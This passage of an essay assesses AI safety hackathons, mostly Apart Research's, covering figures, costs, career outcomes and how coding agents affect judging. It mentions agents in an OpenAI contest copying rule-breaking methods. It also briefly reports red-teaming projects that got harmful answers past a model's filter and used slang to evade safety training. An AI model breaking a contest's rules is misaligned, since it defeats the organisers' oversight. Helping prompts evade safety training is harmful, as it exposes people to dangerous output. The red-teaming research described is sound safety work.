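| 2023 only | 17 | 1,000+ | 170+ | 24 | 3 | not given |
| To early 2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 26 |
| To November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 30 |
| To early 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | not given | not given | 22 | not given |

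The newest totals, on Apart Research's page on the events site Meetup, still include 22 papers. Yet in November 2025 Apart Research listed at least five papers that the NeurIPS conference or its workshops had accepted since June. Dividing the old count of fellows by the new count of participants would therefore understate the share of participants who become fellows.

The 2023 figures come closest to describing a single cohort. Apart Research reported that 10 of its 24 fellows had finished their research, with three papers accepted and five under review. Two fellows were on track for research positions.

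### What happened at individual events

At Apart's language-model hackathon in autumn 2022, 15 people submitted seven projects after 44 hours. One team wrote 123 prompts to get harmful answers out of GPT-3. They judged 115 of the answers dangerous, but OpenAI's filter flagged only 22. Another team raised a model's score on a reasoning task from 35% to 81% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, a technique other researchers had already introduced.

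Participants' own estimates of how likely they were to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) rose by 12.5% on average. This is weak evidence because the group was very small and plans stated at the end of a weekend event may not last. It is also unclear whether the figure means percentage points.

Code Red, the hackathon that Apart ran with METR in March 2024, was closer to paid contract work. METR wanted tasks for testing AI models, and the organisers offered three times what a professional would earn for doing each one. The announcement, *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, said that a task that takes a software engineer ten hours could pay $4,500. Apart Research's *From Idea to Impact* reports that more than 100 participants came up with 230 ideas and implemented 28 of them. METR also hired one participant, a serial entrepreneur with a background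 in physics and robotics, and Apart Research says this was largely because of the event.

In June 2026 Apart held a hackathon with 17 in-person hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Jose Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, ran the Bogotá hub from a rented house. Gelves (2026) reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 179 people applied for about 40 places. On the Friday, 33 turned up, and 25 of them submitted a report. The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, and Apart paid most of it. These figures exclude Gelves's unpaid time and the prizes and judging that Apart covered centrally.

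Two of the hub's 11 projects won and two received honourable mentions. Worldwide, there were 13 such awards for 216 submissions. Apart had reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so the overall ranking is a fairer measure. The hub still did well on it, with six of its 11 projects in the top fifth, compared with about two expected by chance.

Afterwards, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves advises treating this result with caution. About half of the attendees did not answer, and people who spend a weekend on AI safety are likely to have been interested already.

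Volunteers in Mexico ran two hubs for the same event at about $35 per attendee, partly because the venues were free. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) report in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* that 65 people attended and submitted 19 projects, and that no attendee had done AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards research questions.

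Montalvo and colleagues concluded that prior experience mattered less than they had expected, but their results don't fit that conclusion very well, since only four of the 19 projects reached the top half of the ranking. Gelves's hub did far better. He had asked applicants what problem they would work on and favoured people who had already engaged with AI safety. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle how much preparation matters. One Mexican project, on how a middle-sized power could regulate AI, did go on to Apart's fellowship.

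Organisers can also add AI safety to an event that people attend for other reasons. Yixiong Hao, who co-directed a student group at Georgia Tech, did this in 2024 at a general AI hackathon with about 350 participants. Sixteen teams entered the safety track. He considered six of the projects solid and the rest mostly noise, since teams could submit the same project to as many tracks as they liked. He estimated that about 20 people engaged seriously with the subject, and thought he could have doubled the number of solid projects with more of a presence at the venue.

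### People who credit Apart

Zainab Majid credited Apart Research, in a testimonial it published, with starting her on everything she has done in AI security. She has a master's degree in physics from Oxford and used to work at the security firm Stroz Friedberg, according to MATS's *Zainab Ali Majid*. She later co-founded Asymmetric Security, which uses AI to investigate cyberattacks and raised $4.2 million in early funding.

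Majid's path is good evidence for the value of Apart's fellowship and its contacts, but weaker evidence for the value of hackathons. Haimes invited her to join the team after Code Red, so she didn't have to prove herself over a weekend, and she brought nearly a decade of experience that the team lacked.

Apart Research collected other cases for its November 2025 appeal. Cameron Tice, who founded the research organisation Geodesic Research, said his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. Philip Quirke went from IT work with no AI experience to leading research at the AI company Martian, and produced five papers along the way. Luke Marks, later a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated the fellowship had saved him a year and a half to two years. He is better placed than most to judge, but he can't know what he would have done without it.

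### Why the route appeals

A hackathon takes one weekend, which is a small commitment for someone with a job or a family. It also reaches people who know things that researchers in San Francisco or London probably don't. One of the winning teams in Bogotá compiled data on how armed groups in Colombia use modified commercial drones. A Mexican team tested whether regional slang could get around a model's safety training.

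Organisers can then pick people for what they produce, regardless of credentials, and some of the more selective programmes do something similar. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that "costly signals" matter most in an application. His examples were good research, a finished product and a strong reference from someone important. About 15% of MATS fellows already have a doctorate, but about 20% have no bachelor's degree, which suggests good work can make up for missing qualifications. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who works on interpretability, has applicants spend ten hours on a small research project, which is similar to a hackathon.

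A weekend report is a modest version of what Kidd described, though. He said fellows with research experience do much better on average, and people gain little of it in a few days. MATS also uses coding tests for some applicants. A weekend report is most useful when the team keeps working on it, as Haimes's did, and finds someone who can vouch for them.

### How much of this is the hackathon's doing?

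Some of the people who got jobs would have found another way into the field. Haimes had already taken a course, started a podcast and begun a research project before he entered, so he was not a typical beginner. To estimate a hackathon's effect, researchers would need to compare participants with similar people who did not attend one, and no such study seems to be public. There also seems to be no independent evaluation of Apart's programmes.

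Most of the evidence comes from people with a reason to present it favourably. Apart published its early 2025 totals while asking for $954,800, and Gelves and the Mexican organisers ended their accounts by looking for support. Hao was more critical of his own event than most, but Apart had supported the event and quotes his praise on its website.

The count of placements may still be too low. Apart Research says it kept limited data on people who attended at local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it about further career changes. Even a complete count wouldn't show how many of those people needed the hackathon to change careers.

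A fair comparison would not be hard to set up. Gelves turned away more than 100 applicants, and a future organiser could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then ask everyone a year later what they were doing. Apart already scores submissions, so it could also compare teams that narrowly made it into the fellowship with teams that narrowly missed. Such a comparison would be more informative than another satisfaction survey, though it would take several events to get enough people.

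The low price of a hackathon weekend can also give a misleading idea of what it costs to get someone into the field. Apart Research had raised about $680,000 in the year before its early 2025 appeal. If it spent all of that, and half of its 26 placements came in that year, each placement cost about $52,000. This is a crude estimate, and the money also paid for research, but it is closer to the real cost than the $35 or $104 for a weekend.

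Critics could also point out that most weekend projects achieve little. Apart had 22 papers from 485 reports, and Haimes's own team found no clear sign of inflated scores in GPT-4 until they redid the work. Apart answers that the weekend is only a filter, and calls letting most people go after a sprint "a feature". They leave with some research experience and a report to show others, while Apart spends its money on the strongest participants. This is a reasonable way to run a programme with about four full-time staff, though it is less comforting for someone who has just decided to change careers.

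Such people have few places to go next. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. Organisations have the money to hire, he said, but want people good enough to be worth the time it takes to manage them, and many who retrain don't reach that level. Gelves found a similar problem on a smaller scale in Bogotá, where participants wanted to continue but he had only his evenings and weekends to help them. He concluded that the limit was organisers' time, not money, though he also asked for funding to do the work full-time.

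Newcomers have more options than Haimes had in 2023. MATS places about 120 fellows in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. SPAR, a part-time programme that matches newcomers with mentors, opened 130 projects in spring 2026 and does not require research experience. Some sprints also connect participants directly with employers. At one in January 2026, Apart Research offered a fast track to job interviews at Lucid Computing, which co-hosted the event. MATS and SPAR don't require applicants to have entered a hackathon, so they compete with hackathons as well as offering a next step after them.

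### What a weekend project shows now

In 2023, working code and a clear report were decent evidence that their authors could program and write. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code largely on their own, have made both much easier to produce.

METR helped run an early test of this in San Francisco in 2025, at a hackathon that randomly split 37 teams into AI-assisted and unaided groups. The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reported that three teams from each group reached the final. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, the runner-up in an Anthropic contest produced more than 39,000 lines of code in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Meet the winners of our Built with Opus 4.6 Claude Code hackathon*. He credited his own knowledge of how to design and test systems. Anthropic sells the agent he used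 and had a strong incentive to choose a flattering example, but it is clearly no longer possible to tell much about people from how much code they submit.

Better evidence comes from an eight-week OpenAI contest to build very small language models. It drew more than 1,000 people, and the vast majority of those who submitted entries mentioned using agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that agents made it easier to take part and to try speculative ideas, but harder to work out who deserved credit. Many entries were small changes to the leading ones, and some agents copied methods that broke the rules. OpenAI built an AI tool to flag submissions for human review because there were too many to check by hand.

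OpenAI still found the contest useful for spotting people with good judgement and persistence. Apart can't count on the same result, because a weekend leaves little time to show persistence and an open-ended report has no automatic score. Apart does not seem to have published anything on how agents have changed its sprints.

Judges can still learn a lot by questioning a team. Montalvo and colleagues report that Daniel Hernández, one of the mentors in Mexico, was impressed that participants could say where their solution broke and what they had assumed. Nanda already does something similar. Applicants may use AI for his ten-hour task, but they have to find something interesting and present it to him.
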